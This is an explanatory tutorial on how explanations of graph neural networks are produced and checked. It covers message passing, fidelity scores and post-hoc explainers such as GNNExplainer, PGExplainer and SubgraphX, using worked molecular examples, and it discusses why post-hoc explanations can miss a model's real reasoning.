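# Explaining graph neural networks: explanations made after training and explanations built into the model

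## What is a graph neural network, and what counts as explaining one?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Molecules are the usual example, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Social networks and collections of papers that cite one another can also be represented as graphs. Researchers train GNNs to predict, for instance, whether a compound is toxic or whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain.

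Such a network outputs a probability without explaining it. A chemist deciding whether to spend months on a compound would want to know which atoms the prediction depended on. One broad approach is to train the network for accuracy alone and then run a separate explanation method on the finished model. The other is to design the network so that it computes an explanation as part of making its prediction. Both often produce a picture of the molecule with a few atoms highlighted. Checking whether the network really used those atoms is harder, and much of the research on explaining GNNs addresses this problem.

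### From atoms to a prediction

Ethanol is commonly represented without its hydrogens, which leaves three nodes in a row: carbon, carbon, oxygen. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its node features, which describe that node alone. The simplest useful list marks the element, say (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. The two carbons therefore start with identical features, although only one is next to the oxygen.

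Message passing is the step that tells them apart. In each round, or layer, every node collects the lists of its neighbours, combines them with its own and ends up with a new list. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight published models fit this one scheme: a message function computes what travels along each edge, an update function merges the sum of the messages into the node's list, and a readout function turns the final lists into a prediction for the graph. The best-known special case is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. For a single node *v* its update is

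$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\; W^{(k)} h_u^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the node's list after *k* layers, known as its embedding, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W^{(k)}$ is a table of weights that the network learns in training and applies to every node, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating the rest. Kipf and Welling included the self-connection in this division because adding it separately could make the numbers grow or shrink uncontrollably over many layers.

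In ethanol the values of *d* are 2, 3 and 2. If $W$ leaves the lists unchanged (a trained network would alter them), one layer gives (0.91, 0) for the end carbon, (0.74, 0.41) for the middle carbon and (0.41, 0.50) for the oxygen. The two carbons now have different embeddings, but the end carbon has still received nothing from the oxygen, which is two steps away. A second layer changes the end carbon's embedding to (0.76, 0.17), where the 0.17 comes from the oxygen by way of the middle carbon. In general, a node's embedding after *k* layers depends on everything within *k* steps of it.

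To classify the whole molecule, the network combines the three second-layer lists into one, a step called pooling or readout. Adding them up gives (2.05, 0.92), the graph embedding of ethanol, which a final layer converts into class probabilities. The sum is the same whatever order the atoms are in, a property that Gilmer and colleagues require of any readout. Taking the maximum in each position would also work.

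By the time of pooling in this calculation, every atom's list contains information from the other atoms, so a large number at one atom is weak evidence that this atom mattered. The plain GCN also ignores bond type, which matters for explanation because different molecules can look identical to it. Acetaldehyde has a double bond to oxygen but the same three heavy atoms in the same order, so it would get exactly the same embedding. Among other designs, a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) puts the combined lists through a small neural network in each layer.

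Pooling is only necessary when the prediction concerns a whole graph. Kipf and Welling's experiments classified nodes. Their Cora data set is a single graph of 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links, and the network had to sort the papers into seven classes after seeing 20 labelled papers from each. It predicted each paper's class from the embedding of that paper's node. In graph classification, the input is many separate graphs, such as a few hundred molecules, with one label each. The task also determines what an explanation can point to. Only the part of the graph within *k* steps of a node can affect the prediction for that node, and explanation methods are limited to that neighbourhood, as Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) note in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explanations. Any atom in a molecule could be part of the explanation for the molecule's label.

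### Explaining afterwards, or on the way

A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after training, for a GNN that has no explanation in its design and is therefore called a black-box model. A built-in explanation is one that the model computes and uses while predicting. *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes explanations from a self-explaining network as "actually used during classification". Some built-in designs pick out part of the graph and classify from that part. The ProtGNN model compares the input with prototypes, which are learned embeddings that each represent a typical case of a class.

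The vocabulary is not settled. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls a model "interpretable" if it can itself give understandable reasons, as a decision tree can, and "explainable" if it remains a black box that people might understand using post-hoc methods. Other writers use the two words interchangeably, and papers on built-in explanations also use "self-explainable", "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable".

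Both post-training and built-in methods usually produce an explanation subgraph, the part of the input graph offered as the reason for one prediction. Many methods first give each edge or atom an importance score, and someone then has to choose a cut-off or a fixed number of top-scoring edges to get a subgraph. A few methods instead describe the model as a whole, for example by generating an artificial graph that the model assigns to a given class with high probability.

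Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a built-in explanation is not necessarily correct just because the model made it. They say that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking like any other, and that built-in and post-hoc explanations should face the same tests. Their example is attention weights, which many researchers had read as explanations until later work cast doubt on them. The paper is about language processing, but its definitions carry over well to graph neural networks.

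### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be tested for faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model relied on, or for plausibility, which is how well it matches what people expect the reason to be. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate, since an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose a GNN trained to predict whether compounds cause mutations relies on chlorine, because the mutagenic compounds in its training data happened to contain chlorine more often than the harmless ones. Given a benzene ring with a nitro group (NO2) at one end and a chlorine atom at the other, it correctly predicts "mutagenic". An explanation method highlights the nitro group. Nitro groups are a known cause of mutations, so a chemist finds this convincing and wrongly concludes that the network has learned some chemistry. The prediction was based on the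 chlorine, and the network would also predict "mutagenic" for a chlorinated compound without a nitro group.

The explanation in this case was plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst combination. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

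Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse with graphs because many benchmarks come with a "ground truth", a substructure that researchers know determines the label. Comparing explanations with this substructure may not test faithfulness, as Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*. Several patterns can yield the correct label, and a trained network may rely on a different one, or may simply be a poor predictor that uses something else. An explanation that accurately reported what the network used would then score badly. Agreement with the known pattern is evidence of plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think the network uses that pattern.

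### Three scores for faithfulness

Nobody can read a network's true reasons off the network itself, so the usual approach is to change the input and see whether the output changes. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is removed or changed. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself is removed or changed. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) defines three scores based on these ideas. In these scores, *G* is the whole graph, *E* is the explanation subgraph and *C* is the rest of the graph. The label $y$ is the true class, $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts from *G*, and $\hat y^{E}$ and $\hat y^{C}$ are the classes it predicts from *E* alone and from *C* alone. The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

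$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \left|\mathbb{1}\{\hat y = y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{E} = y\}\right| \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+ = \left|\mathbb{1}\{\hat y = y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{C} = y\}\right|$$

$$\mathrm{Unf} = 1 - \exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{c} p(c \mid G)\,\ln\frac{p(c \mid G)}{p(c \mid E)}$$

Fid⁻ measures sufficiency, and low values are good because the explanation alone should produce the same prediction. Fid⁺ measures necessity, and high values are good because removing the explanation should change the prediction. Unfaithfulness (Unf) is similar to Fid⁻ but smoother, and is also better when low. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The exponential maps this divergence to the range from 0 to 1.

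The chlorine molecule serves to try them out. Say the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 on the whole molecule. Cutting the molecule up in two different ways gives invented results like these:

| Explanation | "Mutagenic" from the explanation alone | "Mutagenic" from the rest alone | Fid⁻ (low is good) | Fid⁺ (high is good) | Unf (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
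| Chlorine atom | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

For the chlorine atom, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), about 0.037, so Unf is 1 − exp(−0.037), or 0.04. The nitro group, which a chemist would favour as the explanation, has a divergence of 0.79 and an Unf of 0.55, and it fails on all three scores.

Scores are averaged over a test set. With two classes, a Fid⁻ of 0.14 means that the explanation alone flipped the prediction for 14% of the graphs. Counting flips ignores a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.51 but fully counts one from 0.51 to 0.49, so many papers use the drop in the probability of the predicted class instead. In that version, the nitro group has a Fid⁻ of 0.60 and a Fid⁺ of 0.02, and the chlorine atom has 0.10 and 0.55. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still follows this protocol.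 Without the absolute value, the probability version can be negative. When Yuan and colleagues tested the post-hoc method SubgraphX on tweets turned into graphs of words, its Fid⁻ was about −0.11, meaning that the model on average gave its original answer a higher probability when it saw only the chosen words than when it saw the full tweet.

The names also vary. Rathee and colleagues call the two probability drops "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness", which is awkward because a low "sufficiency" value means the explanation is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻. With the probabilities above, this score is 0.04 for the nitro group and 0.68 for the chlorine.

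These scores mean little without the size of the explanation, because the whole graph is always a perfectly sufficient explanation of itself but a useless one. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods at equal sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. The nitro group covers three of the ten heavy atoms (sparsity 0.7) and the chlorine covers one (0.9), so the better explanation here is also the smaller one. A more serious concern is that a lone chlorine atom is unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces failures of the Fid scores to such off-distribution inputs.

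### The recurring test sets

Four collections of graphs turn up again and again in this research, all with two classes. Christiansen and colleagues give these sizes:

| Test set | Graphs | Average nodes | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 molecules | 17.9 | whether the compound causes mutations in a bacterium |
| BBBP | 2,039 molecules | 24.0 | whether the compound crosses the blood–brain barrier |
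| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 synthetic graphs | 30.0 | whether the planted shape is a house or a five-node cycle |
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 synthetic graphs | 40.0 | whether exactly two of three possible shapes are present |

Chemists associate carbon rings and nitro groups with the mutagenic class in MUTAG, which is why many papers present a highlighted NO2 as a success. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so a test set of one tenth contains about 19, and each prediction changes accuracy by about five percentage points. A different dataset, Mutagenicity, has 4,337 molecules, and *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists it in a table as MUTAG, so results labelled MUTAG are not always comparable.

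The "BA" in the synthetic sets stands for Barabási–Albert, a method of growing random graphs in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. In BA-2Motifs, each such graph has one added shape, either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the set, reports 800 graphs, while later work generally uses 1,000, with 500 per class. Node features also differ between papers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives every node the single value 1, so a network can use only the graph's structure, and its GIN reached 100% test accuracy. Christiansen and colleagues instead give each node the number of edges and triangles it belongs to. Only the house contains a triangle, so these features already give some information about which shape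 a graph has.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced BAMultiShapes, a classification task designed so that no single shape decides the label. Each graph may contain a house, a grid and a wheel, in any combination. Graphs with exactly two of these shapes are in class 1, and all other graphs are in class 0. A house is part of the reason for the label in some graphs and irrelevant in others. A graph with none of the shapes is in class 0 because they are missing, which no subgraph can show.

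## How do explanation methods that run after training work?

A post-hoc method takes a trained GNN with fixed weights and looks for the parts of an input that a given prediction depended on. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) sorts these methods into three families. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each number in the input, and surrogate methods fit a simpler model that imitates the GNN around one input. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX are all perturbation methods, but they search for explanations in quite different ways.

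### GNNExplainer: a new mask for every prediction

The obvious way to find the best explanation subgraph is to try them all. A molecule with 26 bonds, about the average in BBBP, has 67 million possible subsets of bonds, so this is rarely practical. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, instead give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. These weights form a soft mask, which the method adjusts by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. The goal is the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

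$$\max_{G_S}\; \mathrm{MI}\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the subgraph reduces that uncertainty. The GNN is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task becomes finding the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain. Taken literally, this objective also rewards a subgraph that makes the model certain of the opposite class. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise in practice avoids the problem by naming the predicted class $\hat y$. In simplified notation it is

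$$\min_{m}\; -\ln P(\hat y \mid A \odot m,\; X) \;+\; 0.005 \sum_{e} m_e$$

where $A$ is the table of which nodes share an edge, $m_e$ is the mask weight of edge *e*, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight. The second term is the size penalty. Suppose the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90. Dropping a bond saves 0.005. If the probability then falls to 0.899, the first term rises by only 0.001 and the bond goes. If it falls to 0.89, the first term rises by 0.011 and the bond stays. A further penalty on the entropy of each weight pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, since a bond with a weight of 0.5 is neither in the explanation nor out of it.

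Each explanation takes 100 to 300 rounds of running the GNN on the masked graph, calculating the loss and adjusting the mask. The method then discards edges whose weights fall below a cut-off. To explain a prediction about a whole graph, it keeps the largest connected piece, using the highest cut-off that leaves a piece of at least the size the user chose. Ying and colleagues set this size to 10 for real data. For synthetic graphs, they set it to the size of the planted shape, which a user with real data would not know.

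A second mask covers the node features, and the experiments kept at most five features. The method replaces masked features with values drawn at random from the data instead of setting them to zero, because zero may itself be informative.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their mathematics. Their objective averages over many random subgraphs, but the method runs the GNN once on a single averaged graph with fractional edges. This substitution is justified if the GNN is a convex function, which neural networks generally are not. They defend it by reporting that it led to good explanations in their experiments. The method also requires a GNN that accepts fractional edges, and Vu and Thai (2020) found in *PGM-Explainer* that most GNN libraries at the time did not support them.

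### PGExplainer: one network for all inputs

GNNExplainer starts from nothing for every new graph. PGExplainer, the method of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keeps nearly the same objective but trains one small neural network to produce the masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network reads the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN has computed for the two end nodes, and it outputs one number:

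$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i ; z_j])$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural network, here with one hidden layer of 64 units. When the GNN classifies nodes, the input also includes the embedding of the node being classified, because a citation link can matter for one paper's class and not for another's. The output $\omega_{ij}$ is converted to the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation, so $\omega_{ij} = 2$ gives a probability of 0.88.

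During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs using these probabilities and runs the GNN on them. A strict yes-or-no draw would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so the method uses a smoothed draw:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln \epsilon - \ln(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps any number into that range, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With $\omega = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the edge gets a weight of 0.60 at a temperature of 5, 0.73 at a temperature of 2, and almost exactly 1 near zero. Low temperatures give cleaner subgraphs but make training harder, and the original experiments lower $\tau$ from 5 to 2 over 30 passes through the training graphs. The loss compares the class probabilities from the sampled subgraph with those from the whole graph, and adds the same kinds of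 size and entropy penalties as GNNExplainer.

Explaining a new graph then takes one run of the GNN to get the embeddings and one run of the small network per edge. The result is a ranking of edges, and the user decides how many to keep. PGExplainer does not explain node features. The paper also describes two optional penalties. One applies only when the total edge weight exceeds a budget, and the other discourages selecting an edge without its neighbouring edges, because nothing else in the method keeps the selected edges connected.

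The small network takes as input embeddings that contain information from nearby atoms, so a high score for one bond may partly reflect other parts of the molecule.

### SubgraphX: searching for a connected piece

An explanation made of scattered bonds is hard for a chemist to interpret, and adding up the scores of single edges can miss their combined effect. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces SubgraphX, a method that searches directly among connected subgraphs and ranks the candidates with a score.

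The search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for exploring a tree of choices that is too large to list in full. It goes from the top of the tree to the bottom many times, records how good each end point was, and uses those records to choose its next route. In SubgraphX, the top of the tree is the whole graph, and each step down removes one node along with its edges. If this splits the graph, only the largest piece survives. The route ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each step the search picks the removal *a* with the highest value of

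$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of the end points that the search has reached through *a*, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after the removal, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has chosen *a*. The sum runs over all removals available at that step. Suppose one removal has $Q = 0.40$ after three visits and another has $Q = 0.30$ after one, with $R = 0.30$ for both and $\lambda = 5$. The totals are 1.15 and 1.80, so the search tries the less explored removal even though its average is lower. The bonus added to $Q(a)$ shrinks as the search chooses *a* more often. Yuan and colleagues run 20 such routes per graph, consider at most 12 removals at each step, and return the best subgraph found at the end of a route.

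For the score, they use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ is one player, every other node is a player too, and the gain is the model's probability for the predicted class. The Shapley value is the average increase in that probability when the candidate joins a group *S* of other players:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

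*P* is the set of all players and *f* is the model's output when only the listed players are present. The example calculation uses the chlorinated molecule from the previous section. To keep it short, the nitro group and the benzene ring each count as one player. The probabilities not given earlier are invented.

| Already present | "Mutagenic" without chlorine | "Mutagenic" with chlorine | Increase | Weight |
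|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| nitro group | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1/6 |
| ring | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1/6 |
| nitro group and ring | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1/3 |

The chlorine's Shapley value is the weighted sum, 0.58. The same calculation gives about 0.06 each for the nitro group and the ring. The three values add up to 0.70, the difference between the whole molecule (0.90) and nothing (0.20). This property, called efficiency, is one of four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

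The full sum quickly becomes too large to compute. In a 24-atom molecule, a five-atom candidate leaves 19 other atoms as players, and these form 524,288 groups. SubgraphX therefore counts only the nodes within *L* steps of the candidate as players, where *L* is the number of GNN layers, and averages over 100 sampled groups. For graph classification, limiting the players is an approximation, because the pooling step still combines information from distant atoms.

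A node that is "absent" from a group stays in the graph with its features set to zero. Yuan and colleagues chose this over deleting nodes because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in graph structure. The axioms guarantee a fair division of the model's outputs, even if its output for a molecule with half the atoms zeroed out is meaningless.

### Reading gradients and splitting up the output

The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. It can mislead when the model has levelled off. If an output rises with an input *x* up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, although *x* produced the entire output. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real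 input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so *x* gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full output. In general the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows. On a graph, the method can score every node feature. A computer replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps come within 5% of it, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). Choosing the baseline is harder. A black image is a common choice in image classification, but there is no equally natural "empty" molecule.

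Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) introduced GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. Unlike Integrated Gradients, GNN-LRP describes how inputs work together, by tracing the routes that information takes through the network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and passes the prediction score back through the layers, giving each neuron a share based on its contribution. GNN-LRP assigns a share to each walk, a sequence of nodes with one node per layer. In the two-layer ethanol calculation, the oxygen's information reached the end carbon by the walk from oxygen to middle carbon to end carbon.

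Ethanol has 17 walks through two layers and 41 through three, counting those that stay on the same atom for a step. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* gives faster algorithms for finding only the most relevant ones. The user also chooses the rule for dividing the shares. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes one rule that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. The rule depends on the architecture, so a GIN needs a different version from a GCN.

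### Fitting a simple model nearby

PGM-Explainer, a surrogate method by Vu and Thai, builds a small statistical model of the GNN's behaviour around one graph. It creates hundreds or thousands of altered copies of the graph, in which every node has a fixed chance of having its features replaced by the average over all nodes. It runs the GNN on each copy and records which nodes were altered and whether the prediction changed substantially. It then uses statistical tests to discard nodes that show no connection with the prediction.

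PGM-Explainer fits a Bayesian network to the remaining records. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The fitting procedure favors networks that match the records and penalizes complexity. With 800 samples, an extra parameter is worth including only if it improves the log-likelihood by at least 3.3.

Vu and Thai prefer this form because a list of importance scores cannot express that one node matters only in combination with another. In one of their examples, the GNN identifies a node's position in a house shape. The Bayesian network gives the predicted position a probability of 47.2% without information about the surrounding nodes and 65.8% with information about one particular neighbour. Vu and Thai guarantee that the diagram contains everything relevant to the prediction only if some Bayesian network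 can represent the sampled data perfectly. Even then, the diagram describes only how the GNN responds to the kind of alteration used to generate that data.

### Two explainers from 2026

Recent work often keeps the basic idea of altering the graph and running the model again, but changes how the alteration works. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, object to the soft mask itself. Multiplying a message by 0.5 removes information and also makes the message smaller, so a change in the prediction could come from either effect. They found that masking shifted the graph's embedding even when they used the known correct explanation as the mask. NICE instead mixes each message $\mathbf{m}$ with a random vector $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ of the same length:

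$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}} = \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. Its expected squared length is the same for every ρ because the random direction cancels out on average. NICE looks for values of ρ, one per edge, that together restore the prediction while keeping as much noise as possible. It then scores the edges by applying the idea of Integrated Gradients along the path from pure noise to those values.

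SeeExplainer, introduced in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses blocks of the graph as its unit of explanation and forms them before testing anything. It takes the √*n* nodes with the most neighbours as centres, where *n* is the number of nodes, and assigns every other node to a nearby centre. It then splits a block if the two halves have a higher combined ratio of edges to nodes than the whole block. For the chlorinated molecule with the nitro group opposite the chlorine, this gives three blocks: the nitro group, three ring carbons, and the chlorine with the other three carbons.

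SeeExplainer removes each block, and each bond between blocks, and keeps those whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single bond does on average. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a subgraph size. But an explanation can never be finer than the blocks, so in this example the chlorine would always appear with three carbons.

### What the methods need from a model

The methods differ in how much of the GNN they need to reach, which limits where people can use them.

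| Method | Access to the GNN | Result | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | outputs and gradients | subgraph and a few features | subgraph size, number of features, penalties |
| PGExplainer | node embeddings, and gradients while training | score for each edge | number of edges to keep, penalties, temperature |
| SubgraphX | outputs only | connected subgraph | maximum size, number of routes and samples, λ |
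| Integrated Gradients | gradients | score for each input feature | baseline, number of steps |
| GNN-LRP | weights and activations | score for each walk | propagation rule, number of walks to show |
| PGM-Explainer | outputs only | Bayesian network of a few nodes | chance of alteration, number of samples, maximum size |
| NICE | messages in every layer, and gradients | score for each edge | penalties on size and on variation under noise |
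| SeeExplainer | outputs only | subgraph made of blocks and edges | none |

None of these methods changes the GNN. Ying and colleagues present this as a main advantage of GNNExplainer, which needs neither a new architecture nor retraining. PGExplainer trains a network, but it is separate from the GNN. A company that already uses a GNN to screen compounds could therefore add explanations without retesting the model, because its predictions stay the same. It could also apply several explainers to one prediction, or switch to a better one later. SubgraphX, PGM-Explainer and SeeExplainer could even explain another company's model that returns only probabilities, provided it accepts molecules with altered atoms or missing bonds.

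## Why can an explanation made after training miss the model's reasoning?

A post-hoc method uses a separate procedure to explain the GNN without changing it, and the resulting explanation can describe the network wrongly. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations must be wrong at least some of the time. She mainly has in mind simple models built to imitate complicated ones, and her examples come from criminal justice and healthcare.

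### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

If a simple model used as an explanation agreed with the black box on every possible input, it could replace the black box. Rudin concludes that any explanation worth keeping alongside the model must disagree with it on some inputs. She adds that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user cannot know whether it is wrong about a particular decision, and so has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

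A chemist can check whether a particular molecule falls in that 10%. If the chlorine network from the earlier example is explained by the rule "mutagenic if the molecule contains chlorine", the chemist can apply both the rule and the network to the molecule and see whether they agree. Rudin also raises a deeper worry, that two models can give the same answers from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and not race itself. The simple model could then match the scores well and still be wrong about which inputs COMPAS uses.

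Explanation subgraphs are not meant to replace the network, which weakens the first argument. "This prediction depended mainly on the chlorine" leaves out almost everything about how the network works, but it can still be true. In the invented figures given earlier, the prediction changes when the chlorine is removed and hardly changes when the nitro group is removed. Rudin herself suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", and a summary can be accurate about what it covers. Her argument shows that a simple explanation always omits something, but not that the part it includes is false.

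An explanation can miss the model's reasoning simply by leaving out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the class "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. They show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them. Similarly, an explainer could highlight the same ring in a molecule for both "mutagenic" and "harmless".

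An explanation is therefore best judged by whether it is right about the narrow thing it reports. Post-hoc methods for graphs can get even that wrong, for at least four reasons.

### The same answer by another route

Most perturbation methods look for a small part of the graph on which the network gives its original answer. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX in this group. But the network may reach the same answer on that part for a different reason than on the full graph.

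A hypothetical network averages over atoms and predicts "mutagenic" if there is any chlorine, or if more than half of the atoms are oxygen. It predicts "mutagenic" for a benzene ring with a chlorine and a nitro group because of the chlorine, since only two of the ten heavy atoms are oxygen. Given the nitro group alone, the network again predicts "mutagenic", but this time by the oxygen rule, because two of the three atoms are oxygen. The nitro group therefore gets a perfect Fid⁻ of 0, although it played no part in the original prediction. A necessity test would reveal the mistake, since removing the nitro group from the molecule doesn't change the prediction, but GNNExplainer's objective only rewards sufficiency.

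As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the embeddings as well as the answers. They add a term to the explainer's objective that favours fragments whose embeddings are close to that of the whole graph. If the embedding in this example is the share of each element, the nitro group lies 0.80 away from the whole molecule and the chlorine with two neighbouring carbons lies 0.33 away, so the extra term would favour the chlorine. They report that the addition made several existing explainers more faithful and more consistent on real and synthetic data. It requires access to the embeddings, so it cannot be used with a model that returns only probabilities.

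### Two nitro groups

A second invented network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 whenever a molecule has at least one nitro group, and 0.20 otherwise. For a benzene ring with two nitro groups, either group alone is a sufficient explanation, and so are both together. Keeping the three bonds of the second group adds 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 to GNNExplainer's size penalty without raising the probability, so the method should drop one group. Which one it drops can depend on where the search starts.

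The resulting picture would be accurate in that the highlighted group is enough for the prediction. But a chemist who replaced that group in the hope of a safer compound would find the prediction unchanged. The usual scores don't help, because each group has a perfect Fid⁻ of 0 but also a Fid⁺ of 0, the worst possible value, since the other group is enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Shapley values handle this case better. Each group adds 0.70 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.35, which at least shows that both are involved.

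Zhao and colleagues trained a GNN to judge the sentiment of sentences, with each sentence turned into a graph of words, and ran GNNExplainer twice on one sentence, labelled positive, about a film. According to the sentence, the film will win no Academy Awards but will charm audiences. The first run picked out "definitely win some hearts", and the second picked out "win academy awards", which the sentence negates.

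A label in the MUTAG dataset can also have more than one valid reason. Agarwal and colleagues count a carbon ring with either an NH2 or an NO2 group as a valid reason for the mutagenic label, and they compare each explanation with whichever valid reason it matches best.

### What the cut-off throws away

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search with fractional edge weights, but the user sees a subgraph containing only the edges whose weights are above some cutoff. The model may respond differently to that subgraph than to the weighted graph used in the search.

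Suppose a network puts a paper in the class "theory" when the messages along its citation links add up to at least 2. The paper has five links, each carrying a message of 1. An explainer gives one link a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.35 each, so the weighted messages total 2.2 and the prediction stays the same. A cut-off of 0.5 then removes all but the first link, which contributes 1 at full strength, so the prediction changes. The weighted total reached 2 only because the four removed links contributed 1.4. Keeping the top two links would restore the prediction, but the second would be an arbitrary choice among four links with equal weights.

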